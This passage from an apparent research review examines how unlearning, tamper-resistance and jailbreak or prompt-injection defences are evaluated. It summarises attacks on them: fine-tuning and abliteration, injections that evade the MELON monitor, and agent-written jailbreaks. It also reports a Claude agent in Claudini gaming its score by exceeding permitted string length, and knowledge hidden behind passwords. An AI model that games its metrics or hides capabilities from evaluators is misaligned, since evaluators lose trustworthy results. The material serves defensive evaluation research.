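A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. According to *RepSelect*, the directions with the most variation on hazardous biology text mainly represent content that also appears in harmless text, such as the words "virus", "RNA" and even "the". Directions with little variation respond to narrower facts, such as a laboratory technique for one strain of rotavirus.

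Fine-tuning concentrates its changes on the shared directions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 34% of the change that a fine-tuning attack made within the directions the developers analysed. Four older unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their changes there, and RepSelect put about 6%. The older methods and the attacker change the same part of the weights, which may explain why relearning is usually easy.

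RepSelect starts from the weight change that would make the forget set less probable. Before applying it, the method shrinks the change along its 512 strongest directions:

new component = (λ_min / λᵢ) × old component

Here λᵢ is the strength of direction i, and λ_min is that of the weakest of the 512 directions. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps a twentieth of its component. Most of what remains lies in directions more specific to the forgotten material.

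A simplified theorem gives the share of an ordinary attack's change that would overlap with this edit. If the attacker's change has the same pattern of strengths σᵢ as the forget set's gradient, and RepSelect removes the top k directions completely, the share is

ε = (sum of σᵢ² for i > k) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

With strengths of 10, 5, 1 and 1 and the top two directions removed, ε is 2/127, or about 1.6%, so over 98% of the attacker's change would go elsewhere. But the theorem assumes that the attacker trains in the ordinary way on similar data. It also doesn't show that the attacker must reverse the edit directly, because changes elsewhere in the weights might let the model produce the answer in another way.

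The developers chose the settings by running 30 trials and looking for the lowest probability of a correct answer after fine-tuning, while limiting how much the model's predictions on ordinary text could change. Most of the five rival methods improved very little with the same search, so 30 attempts at lowering the score are evidently not enough to make just any method look good.

The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each word or piece of a word in the correct answers to held-out WMDP-Bio questions.

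| Attack | Original model | Unlearned with NPO | Unlearned with RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning on related facts restored 1.8 of the 14 points that RepSelect had removed. The other attacks restored almost nothing, although the developers had not used them to choose the settings. This is evidence that RepSelect did more than block one attack. The evidence would be stronger if the other attacks had worked on a comparison model, but they barely affected the NPO model, which had lost only 2.3 points and so had little to restore.

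The developers also designed two attacks for an attacker who knows how RepSelect works. In the first, the attacker shrinks the strongest directions of each training step, as RepSelect does, so that training reaches the part of the weights that RepSelect edited. This raised the Llama model's score from 1.7% to 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures come from a different run than those in the table. In the second, the attacker removes the top 512 directions and trains only in the remaining ones. The best of three step sizes reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

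The first adaptive attack seems to have been weak against every method. In a separate experiment, the developers made models unlearn descriptions of animal abuse. Ordinary fine-tuning completely reversed the unlearning from the best rival methods, but the adaptive attack raised the NPO model's score only from 12.4% to 13.3%, compared with 15.6% for the original model. Since the attack couldn't undo unlearning that ordinary fine-tuning undoes easily, its results against RepSelect are weak evidence of how secure RepSelect is. The attack probably lost most of its ability to learn because it shrank its strongest directions.

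The developers had less reason than an outsider to find an attack that worked. They tried the first adaptive attack on two models with two datasets each, and the second on one model and one dataset. They adjusted the learning rate so that relearning levelled off within ten passes, but they describe no search for attack settings comparable to the 30 trials they ran for the defence. They also don't report trying orthogonalization, an obvious attack to test after it worked on Dang and colleagues' models. They invite other researchers to design more adaptive attacks.

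The evaluation also lacks a model that never learned the material, so the score that ignorance would produce is unknown. RepSelect trains the model to make correct answers less probable, and a model that never learned them might well give them more than 2% probability. A score below that model's would suggest that the weights still contain information about which answers to avoid. The written answers are reassuring, however. After the fine-tuning attack, the RepSelect model's answers contained 16.9% of the words in the correct ones, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best rival. RepSelect also barely reduced the model's general knowledge.

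RepSelect is therefore more promising than TAR, whose resistance disappeared after basic changes to the attack. But RepSelect's resistance applies mainly to knowledge. After fine-tuning on animal abuse text, the RepSelect version of Llama gave harmful answers a probability of 17.8%, higher than the original model's before any attack. Nobody outside the project has yet attacked RepSelect as persistently as Qi and colleagues attacked TAR.

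### Fluent wrong answers

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich, who also helped make the 2023 Harry Potter model, assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals. He trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once they do, rather than trying to stop them.

Training starts with harmful requests that the model refuses. Russinovich removes the model's refusals, collects its answers, and has this attacked model rewrite each answer with a critical detail changed. The defended model then learns to produce these false answers under simulated abliteration. Other parts of the training preserve its refusals and its answers to harmless questions when there is no attack. Further rounds reward it for flawed answers over usable ones.

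A harmless experiment shows that training can tie a behaviour to an attack. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a fixed marker phrase under simulated abliteration. On new prompts, the model wrote the phrase 0.55% of the time before a real attack and 99.98% of the time afterwards. Without the simulated attack in training, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

Seven of the eight defended models met Russinovich's criteria. Once attacked, they gave fatally flawed answers to 51–90% of harmful requests, 27–84 percentage points more than attacked models without the defence. The table compares the answers' apparent quality with the share of good-looking answers that had a fatal flaw. An automatic grader scored apparent quality from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as good-looking. The requests come from StrongREJECT's illegal goods and services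 category.

| Attacked model | Quality, undefended | Quality, defended | Flawed, undefended | Flawed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 2% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 18% | 57% |

An evaluator who scored only whether the answers looked informative would conclude that the defence had failed. On Qwen3.5-27B, the attack would even seem to work better against the defended model. Russinovich reports that a compliance classifier counts nearly all the attacks as successful. Another benchmark gives marks for including the expected information. When Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, none lost any marks.

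In a test of unlearning, this kind of scoring would overestimate how much knowledge an attack had recovered, which is also a weakness of the relevance grade that Hu and colleagues used. A cautious developer may accept an overestimate, but it would unfairly penalise a model that had really forgotten the facts and was making up fluent answers.

Scoring whether the written answers are correct creates the opposite problem, because an evaluator could mistake a defended model's wrong answers for forgetting. After an attack, the defended Qwen3-14B got 16% of the critical details right, compared with about 52% for the undefended version. Yet the defence removed no knowledge that the WMDP multiple-choice questions could detect. A linear probe on the attacked model's activations could also separate flawed answers from the rest, with a score of 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

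Repeated questioning also exposed correct details. Russinovich took 64 answers to each request and combined the most common values for the critical details. This rebuilt a fully usable procedure for 62.5% of the requests tested on Qwen3.5-27B, but only 8.3% on Qwen3-14B. A suite that takes one answer per question could therefore greatly underestimate the knowledge some models retain.

The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4.1 judged which answers had fatal flaws. Recalibrating with an expert's blind review roughly halves the defence's estimated effect, though the estimate remains positive.

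### Knowledge behind a password

The multiple-choice questions could detect the knowledge in these models because Russinovich hadn't tried to hide it from such questions. Roger has warned that developers might be able to hide knowledge more thoroughly if they ever made a model resist fine-tuning. For example, the model could show no hazardous knowledge on ordinary prompts but reveal it when a prompt contained a secret password. An evaluator without the password would fine-tune the model, recover nothing, and report that the knowledge was gone, although it was still in the weights. Roger would then distrust the same method even when its developers had used no password, since the same resistance could be hiding knowledge in that model too.

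Developers can already hide a model's knowledge behind a condition. Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords as the condition, and Fool's Gold uses the attack itself. Making the knowledge resist fine-tuning is harder. In Greenblatt and colleagues' models, fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden knowledge well.

The fine-tuning results for Fool's Gold are mixed. Russinovich trained the attacked Qwen3-14B on harmless examples for 3,000 steps. The share of answers with a fatal flaw fell from 83% to 42%, but the model still got only 16% of critical details right, because many of its answers had become vague instead of correct. The low score may not show resistance to fine-tuning, because the same kind of training also damaged the undefended model and was probably a poor way to recover knowledge from either.

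Training on 100 unchecked harmful answers from another model was more effective. The defended model's share of correct details rose from 16% to 38%, while the undefended model's fell from about 53% to 38% after the same training. Russinovich attributes the result mainly to the information in those answers. But the training set left out requests that closely matched the test requests, so some of the rise may have come from knowledge the model had kept. Russinovich did not study training on verified correct answers, reasoning that an attacker who had them would already have what the defence protects. An evaluator testing for leftover knowledge would want to include that kind of training, using some verified answers to train the model and others to test it.

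So far, no developer has clearly done what Roger warns about. The warning matters most for RepSelect, because the main evidence that RepSelect removes knowledge is low recovery after fine-tuning. Researchers could test this evidence by building a model that keeps the knowledge behind a password and running the same fine-tuning attacks on it without the password. If the attacks brought the knowledge back, RepSelect's low recovery scores would be more convincing, but if they failed, those scores could no longer show that the knowledge was gone.

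## What happened to standard attack suites for image classifiers and jailbreaks?

Researchers who defend image classifiers have faced attacks they know in advance for much longer than those who work on unlearning. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier labels it wrongly. In the most common test, which uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

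A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it would label correctly whatever the attacker did within that limit. Computing this exactly takes too long for large models, so researchers run attacks and report the share of images that the model still labels correctly under all of them. A stronger attack can only lower this figure, so a high score may mean that the attacks were weak. Similarly, an attack that recovers little knowledge from an unlearned model may be too weak to find what remains.

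The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, returns any pixel that has passed the allowed limit to that limit, and repeats.

### Defences that broke the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven seemed robust because they made the gradient useless to an attacker.

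Some defences had a step with no usable gradient. If a classifier first rounds the colours in an image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Other defences added randomness, so a gradient calculated on one run didn't match the next run's. Others put the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

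An attacker can get round each of these. They can run the image through the rounding step but calculate the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. They can deal with randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, and avoid a long chain by searching only among images that the chain wouldn't alter. Using such methods, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven.

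The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The better of the two still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five warning signs of a broken gradient. One is that a random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass it and still depend on an obfuscated gradient.

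### Defenders who attacked their own work

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

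One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the classifier and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are largest, so the classifier's error jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the error nearby. Its creators reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training, but their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed the protection that adversarial training alone would have given.

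Another defence rejected images if the classifier's scores changed in unusual ways when random noise was added. Ordinary attacks produced images that were either unusually easy to push to another label or classified wrongly with unusually high confidence, and the detector caught many of them. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective so that the scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also adjusted the attack for the noise, the detector caught none of the images.

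No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced a suite that automates as much of the work as possible. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

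- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error
- targeted APGD-DLR, which runs the same search with a different objective and tries nine wrong labels in turn
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients

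An image counts as spoiled if any of the four succeeds on it.

The second objective is there because cross-entropy can fail. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large number, which doesn't change a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative, in its untargeted form, is

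DLR = −(z_correct − z_wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_correct is the score of the correct label, z_wrong is the highest score of any wrong label, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is also −0.4.

Users have no settings to tune. The two APGD searches start with large steps and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or the best result has stopped improving, the program halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Croce and Hein fixed everything else in advance for all models, including the number of steps. Adjusting the step size automatically removes a common reason that models appear more robust than they are, which is that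 the attacker chose a bad step size.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper for all but one of 49 published models that had no random component. The exception differed from its reported figure by 0.03 percentage points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of them.

The variety of attacks mattered a great deal. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR, so an evaluator who ran only the first would have thought it highly robust. Croce and Hein still present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

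### A leaderboard with two scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to stop developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. They exclude three kinds of classifier on which standard attacks are unreliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with a random component, and those that run an optimisation on each image before labelling it. They also run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting developers' results.

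AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, because an attack that ignores gradients should find few errors that the gradient attacks missed. A version of k-Winners-Take-All prompted this rule. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues got it down to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, so AutoAttack had exposed most of the false robustness but not all of it.

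When someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard keeps the AutoAttack score and shows the lower score beside it as the "best known" accuracy. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench includes several models whose scores were lowered this way. In the clearest cases, developers had added a component to a classifier that was already fairly robust. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, using the best known figure for the original classifiers.

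| Added component | Original classifier | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked model, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on another model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The added component seemed to help every time under AutoAttack, but every altered classifier did slightly worse than the original under the best known attack. The attacks that showed this were simple. For Stable Neural ODE, the attack used adversarial images made for the original classifier. For MeanSparse, it replaced the component with an approximation when calculating the gradient. The apparent gains were clearly false, though the components may not have done any harm, since people may have attacked the altered classifiers harder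 than the originals. AutoAttack alone would have put MeanSparse at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which shows no warning against it.

These cases are rare on the leaderboard. Of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries, only four (k-Winners-Take-All and the three in the table) have a best known accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack score. The adversarially trained model that was not broken in 2018 is still listed at 44.04% on both measures. AutoAttack therefore seems accurate for models that use plain adversarial training. Its accuracy for other models is hard to judge, because an unchanged score may only mean that nobody has designed an attack for that model.

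Results outside the leaderboard's rules are much worse. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from several layers of the classifier, and combines them with a formula called CrossMax that discounts extreme votes. Its makers tested it with AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeated that test on CIFAR-10 and got 61.8%. They then improved the attack in stages:

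| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tried on the real model | 32.6 |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the randomness | 27.5 |
| The same, with more steps and a different objective | 11.3 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. These figures come from only 100 images, but the small sample can't explain a drop this large. RobustBench would have excluded the defence because it is random. The defence's developers tested it with AutoAttack, but passing AutoAttack is weak evidence that a random defence is robust.

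Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues gave results from a program that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's makers, found the error, but the corrected attack still broke the defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent of AutoAttack has been a fixed list of attack prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers use such lists to test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model will read while working for someone else.

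Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of these defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used four general approaches and picked the one that seemed most promising for each defence:

- a gradient search over the words of the prompt
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second language model to write better attacks
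- an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most successful prompts
- a competition with more than 500 human participants

Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. For two defences that use only prompting, one of which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four detectors, still let through 71% of attacks.

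Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker had details of how it worked. MELON runs the target model a second time with a request to summarise the material it has read, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions again. Without these details, the search reached a 76% success rate. With them, the attacking model wrote injections that told the target model to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

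Gradient searches, the core of AutoAttack, were the least dependable because a prompt can't change by less than a token. On a selected set of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them were trying, but even a good automatic search can miss attacks that somebody will find.

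The twelve defences included Circuit Breakers, which uses representation rerouting, and an attack using reinforcement learning defeated it in every case. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier result in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success on both released models. They made only three changes to the embedding attack that the defence's makers had used in their own evaluation. The makers had chosen a suitable kind of attack but ran too weak a version of it.

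### Later tests of prompt-injection defences

Two studies from 2026 found defences that held up better, and in both the protection was outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the defended model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

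In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks every action a model tries to take against a set of rules. Standard injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a good adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the standard injections, which an attacker who knows the defence can still use. The study also used one small model and a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small data point.

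Neither kind of protection would help a developer who publishes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the checks.

### How far the comparison with unlearning goes

Fine-tuning uses gradients to change a model's weights much as PGD uses them to change an image, so a defence can make it fail in the same way, as TAR did. TAR's developers also knew the attacks in advance, and the attacks' failure looked like real robustness. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that such failures are harder to rule out for weights than for images. A model often has about a thousand times as many weights as an image has pixel values, and a fine-tuning attack has more settings that an evaluator can get wrong.

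The most important difference is the limit on the attacker. An image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing, so researchers can agree on a maximum change. That makes adversarial training possible, because developers can search for the worst image within the limit while they train the model. The limit also helps explain why AutoAttack is dependable for models trained this way. An attacker who has a language model's weights has no such limit. Rando and colleagues point out that fine-tuning would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels.

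Removing the limit also changes what a successful attack proves. One of the five warning signs for image defences is an attack that still fails even with no limit on changes to the image. Such an attack could replace a cat with a dog, so if the classifier's accuracy doesn't fall to zero, something is wrong with the attack. An evaluator could check a fine-tuning attack similarly by training on the test answers. If the score barely rises, the training settings are bad. But a score of 100% wouldn't show what knowledge the model had retained after unlearning.

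For the same reason, RobustBench's second score has no simple equivalent in unlearning. As long as an attack on a classifier stays within the limit, every image it causes the classifier to get wrong is a real failure, so the lowest accuracy anyone has found is always the best estimate of the classifier's robustness. In unlearning, the highest recovery anyone has found may be a worse estimate of what the model still knows than a lower one, if the strongest attack taught the model things that unlearning had removed.

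## Can a suite be designed to stay adequate?

Developers can fit a defence to any suite whose attacks they know. An evaluator might respond by hiding some of the attacks, changing them, writing new ones for each model, or measuring forgetting without an attack.

### Attacks that the developer never sees

An outside evaluator could keep a set of private attacks, run them on each model before release, and report only the scores. A developer can't train against an attack it has never seen, so a model will resist only if its defence also works on attacks of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute's private attack, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, is a small example of this approach.

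None of those 65 models came from someone trying to beat the institute's attack, so the study doesn't show how long secrecy would last against a determined developer. Tampering attacks are also easier to keep secret than prompts sent to a model on the company's servers, which the company can read. Tampering requires a copy of the weights, and an evaluator who has one can work in private.

Scores reveal information about an attack. Hossain and colleagues searched for settings of the Booster defence, using the score after each attack as a guide, until a weak attack barely worked. A developer could run the same search against a secret attack, as long as the evaluator kept returning scores.

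Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model that all retain the same knowledge, and chance differences in training make the secret attack's recovery scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. The lowest score will be about 15 points below the average, although nobody has removed any knowledge. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" doesn't solve this. If each version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

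The evaluator can limit the number of submissions, and can retire and publish attacks after a while. Publication also lets other people check the attacks. Attackers make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did with their image attack, and a developer who fails a secret test can't check the attack for errors.

Secrecy would also be no protection against knowledge hidden behind a password, if a developer ever made such knowledge resist fine-tuning.

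### Searching for better settings

Searching for the strongest attack settings, as TamperBench does with 40 trials per attack, stops a defence from passing just because it makes training unstable at one learning rate. The search also takes a lot of compute, since nine attacks on 21 models at 40 trials each come to 7,560 runs, all on models of at most 8 billion parameters.

For larger models, Hossain and colleagues cut the search to 30 trials and one or two attacks. LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples still brought Qwen3-32B to a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. A short search was enough to break refusals in these two models but might not be enough for a model with a serious defence.

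The search can also favour lucky runs, because it checks the limit on lost general ability with only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the permitted loss is 4.5 points and the standard error is about two points, so some of the selected runs probably damaged the model more than the limit allows.

The results also depend on who searches for attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent red-teamers estimate that the best defences resist several hundred.

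Even a thorough settings search only adjusts an existing attack. *Claudini* (2026) compared attacks tuned this way with attacks written by AI agents. It ran 100 trials of a standard settings search on each of 25 published prompt attacks. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a prompt-injection defence, the best tuned attack succeeded 82% of the time, while an attack written by an agent succeeded every time.

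### Adding attacks as they appear

TamperBench is open source and anyone can contribute an attack, so researchers who notice a gap can fill it. Kuo and colleagues, for example, argue that tests of open-weight defences should include attacks that need no gradients, such as abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Both attacks take so little compute that an attacker would probably try them before fine-tuning.

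Each attack added to a suite makes old and new results harder to compare. Suppose the first version of a suite recovers 20 points from model A. The second version, with one more attack, recovers 30 from model B, but the original attacks alone would have recovered only 15. Model B looks worse only because its test included the extra attack. Averaging across attacks can instead make a model look better. If nine attacks recover an average of 20 points and a tenth recovers nothing, the average falls to 18 with no change in the model.

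A suite's maintainers can number its versions, keep every model's weights, and run each new attack on the old models. For TamperBench's 21 models, that would take 840 runs per attack. An option that takes less compute is to report two scores, one from a core of attacks that never changes and one from the strongest attack known so far, much as RobustBench does for image classifiers. Only the core score would be comparable across years, but it would also be easier to fit a defence to.

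Defenders can train against whatever the suite publishes, as Kuo and colleagues did with abliteration.

### Attacks written for each model

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AI models have since begun to do part of the work, mostly by writing prompts.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) applied this to unlearning. For each question, one language model writes 1,500 prompts, a second judges how much of the forgotten answer each prompt extracts, and the first model rewrites the most successful prompts. Over five rounds, the attack tries up to 4,220 prompts. The table gives its success rates in per cent on 400 TOFU questions and 100 WMDP-Bio questions.

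| Unlearning method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP-Bio, plain question | WMDP-Bio, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0 | 8.25 | 21 | 31 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 60 | 22 | 33 |
| IdkDPO | 0 | 22 | 28 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.5 | 22 | 32 | 93 |

The last two methods train the model to say that it doesn't know. The model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer and can put hints in them, so the figures may be less alarming than they look. The WMDP-Bio results are particularly hard to interpret because the attacker sees the probability of each option and looks for a prompt that favours the right letter for that one question. This could work on a model that knows no biology, which is why Che and colleagues made each attack use one string for every question. Rybak and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the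 material.

When retrained on some of the forgotten WMDP data, the NPO and SimNPO models recovered at a similar pace, although REBEL succeeded almost twice as often on the NPO model. This fits the earlier evidence that recovery under fine-tuning is a poor predictor of vulnerability to prompts, but the hints could account for some of the difference in REBEL's success.

Gupta and colleagues based their attacker on REBEL's and counted any answer scoring above 0.2 as a leak. REBEL's judge did not count answers scoring around 0.8 as leaks. The two judges may use the scale differently, but the lower threshold probably contributed to Gupta and colleagues' high leak rates.

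AI agents can also write the program that searches for prompts. In *Claudini*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 published attacks with their results. It wrote a new attack, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, studied the result and repeated this about 100 times. Against gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that screens messages for harmful content, the best published attack got 19 of 40 dangerous requests through, and the agent's best got 32. The attack that beat MetaSecAlign came from a run on three other models, in which the agent was only trying to make them output random strings.

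*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had a coding agent rewrite whole jailbreak strategies. The resulting strategies beat the strongest existing method by an average of 17 points on models the agent hadn't practised on.

These agents attacked refusals and defences against prompt injection. There seems to be no published study yet of agents writing fine-tuning attacks on unlearned or tamper-resistant models. They look suited to the work, since breaking TAR took little more than a different learning-rate schedule. However, *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark in which the best agents succeeded only 21% of the time against real-world defences for image classifiers.

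An evaluator would also have to stop the agent from cheating. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements, then lengthened its strings beyond the permitted size and tried many random seeds. The score it was optimising improved, but the attack did no better on new cases. In a fine-tuning attack, the obvious way to cheat is to train on the test answers. The evaluator would need to keep those answers away from the agent and apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the material.

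Developers can use the same agents to find and patch weaknesses before the official test. That might produce a better defence, or one that resists only the attacks such agents tend to write. The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined published ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. A defence unlike any previous one could therefore resist them for some time even if it is weak.

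### Measuring without attacking

*SMI* (2026) argues that auditors who rely on attacks can mistake a failed attack for forgetting. A test that doesn't rely on attacks would avoid this mistake.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look for the answer in the model's activations. Activation patching copies activations from one model into another while it runs. Their test uses the original model, the unlearned model and a retain-only model, and has four steps:

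1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its activations with the retain-only model's at the positions where it predicts the answer. Call the resulting fall in log-probability D_retain.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall D_unlearned.
4. Repeat for every layer, leaving out those where D_retain is close to zero.

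If the unlearned model's activations still carry the answer, the original model's later layers can use them, and D_unlearned is small. The erased share at a layer is D_unlearned / D_retain, limited to between 0 and 1. The unlearning depth score is a weighted average:

depth = (sum of D_retain × erased share) / (sum of D_retain)

A score of 0 means that the answer is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain-only model.

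In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the model had learned to say that it didn't know. At layer 13, the retain-only model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, so the erased share was 23%. The score across all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, another internal measure, which converts a layer's activations directly into word predictions, gave 0.801 because unlearning had changed the activations into a form that the original model's later layers could decode but this direct conversion couldn't.

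Lee and colleagues compared their depth score with 19 other metrics, using versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU. They first tested how well each metric separated 30 models trained on the authors to be forgotten from 30 trained without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the depth score reached 0.971, and TOFU's truth ratio came second with 0.947. They then used 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods, to check how stable each metric was under 4-bit quantization and one round of relearning. The depth score again came first, with 0.932 out of 1.

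They conclude that evaluators could use the depth score and skip the quantization and relearning tests. But the score's stability is weak support for that, since a metric that gave every model 0.5 would be perfectly stable. To justify skipping the attacks, researchers would have to show that attacks recover little unlearned knowledge from models with high depth scores.

There is some reason to doubt it, because the score measures whether the answer is present in the activations when the model reads a particular question, and the weights might still hold a fact that doesn't appear there. For example, the noise RMU adds to the activations would disrupt the original model's predictions and raise the score. The RMU model that Lee and colleagues selected scored 0.667 and the NPO model 0.619, yet in Łucki and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning recovered far more knowledge from the RMU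 model than from the NPO model. This comparison is only weak evidence, since the two studies used different models and data.

The need for a retain-only model limits the test to small experiments. Without one, an evaluator can use only the unlearned model's activations. This version of the test ranked the 150 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.994), but it gives no fixed reference for judging whether any of them has forgotten enough.

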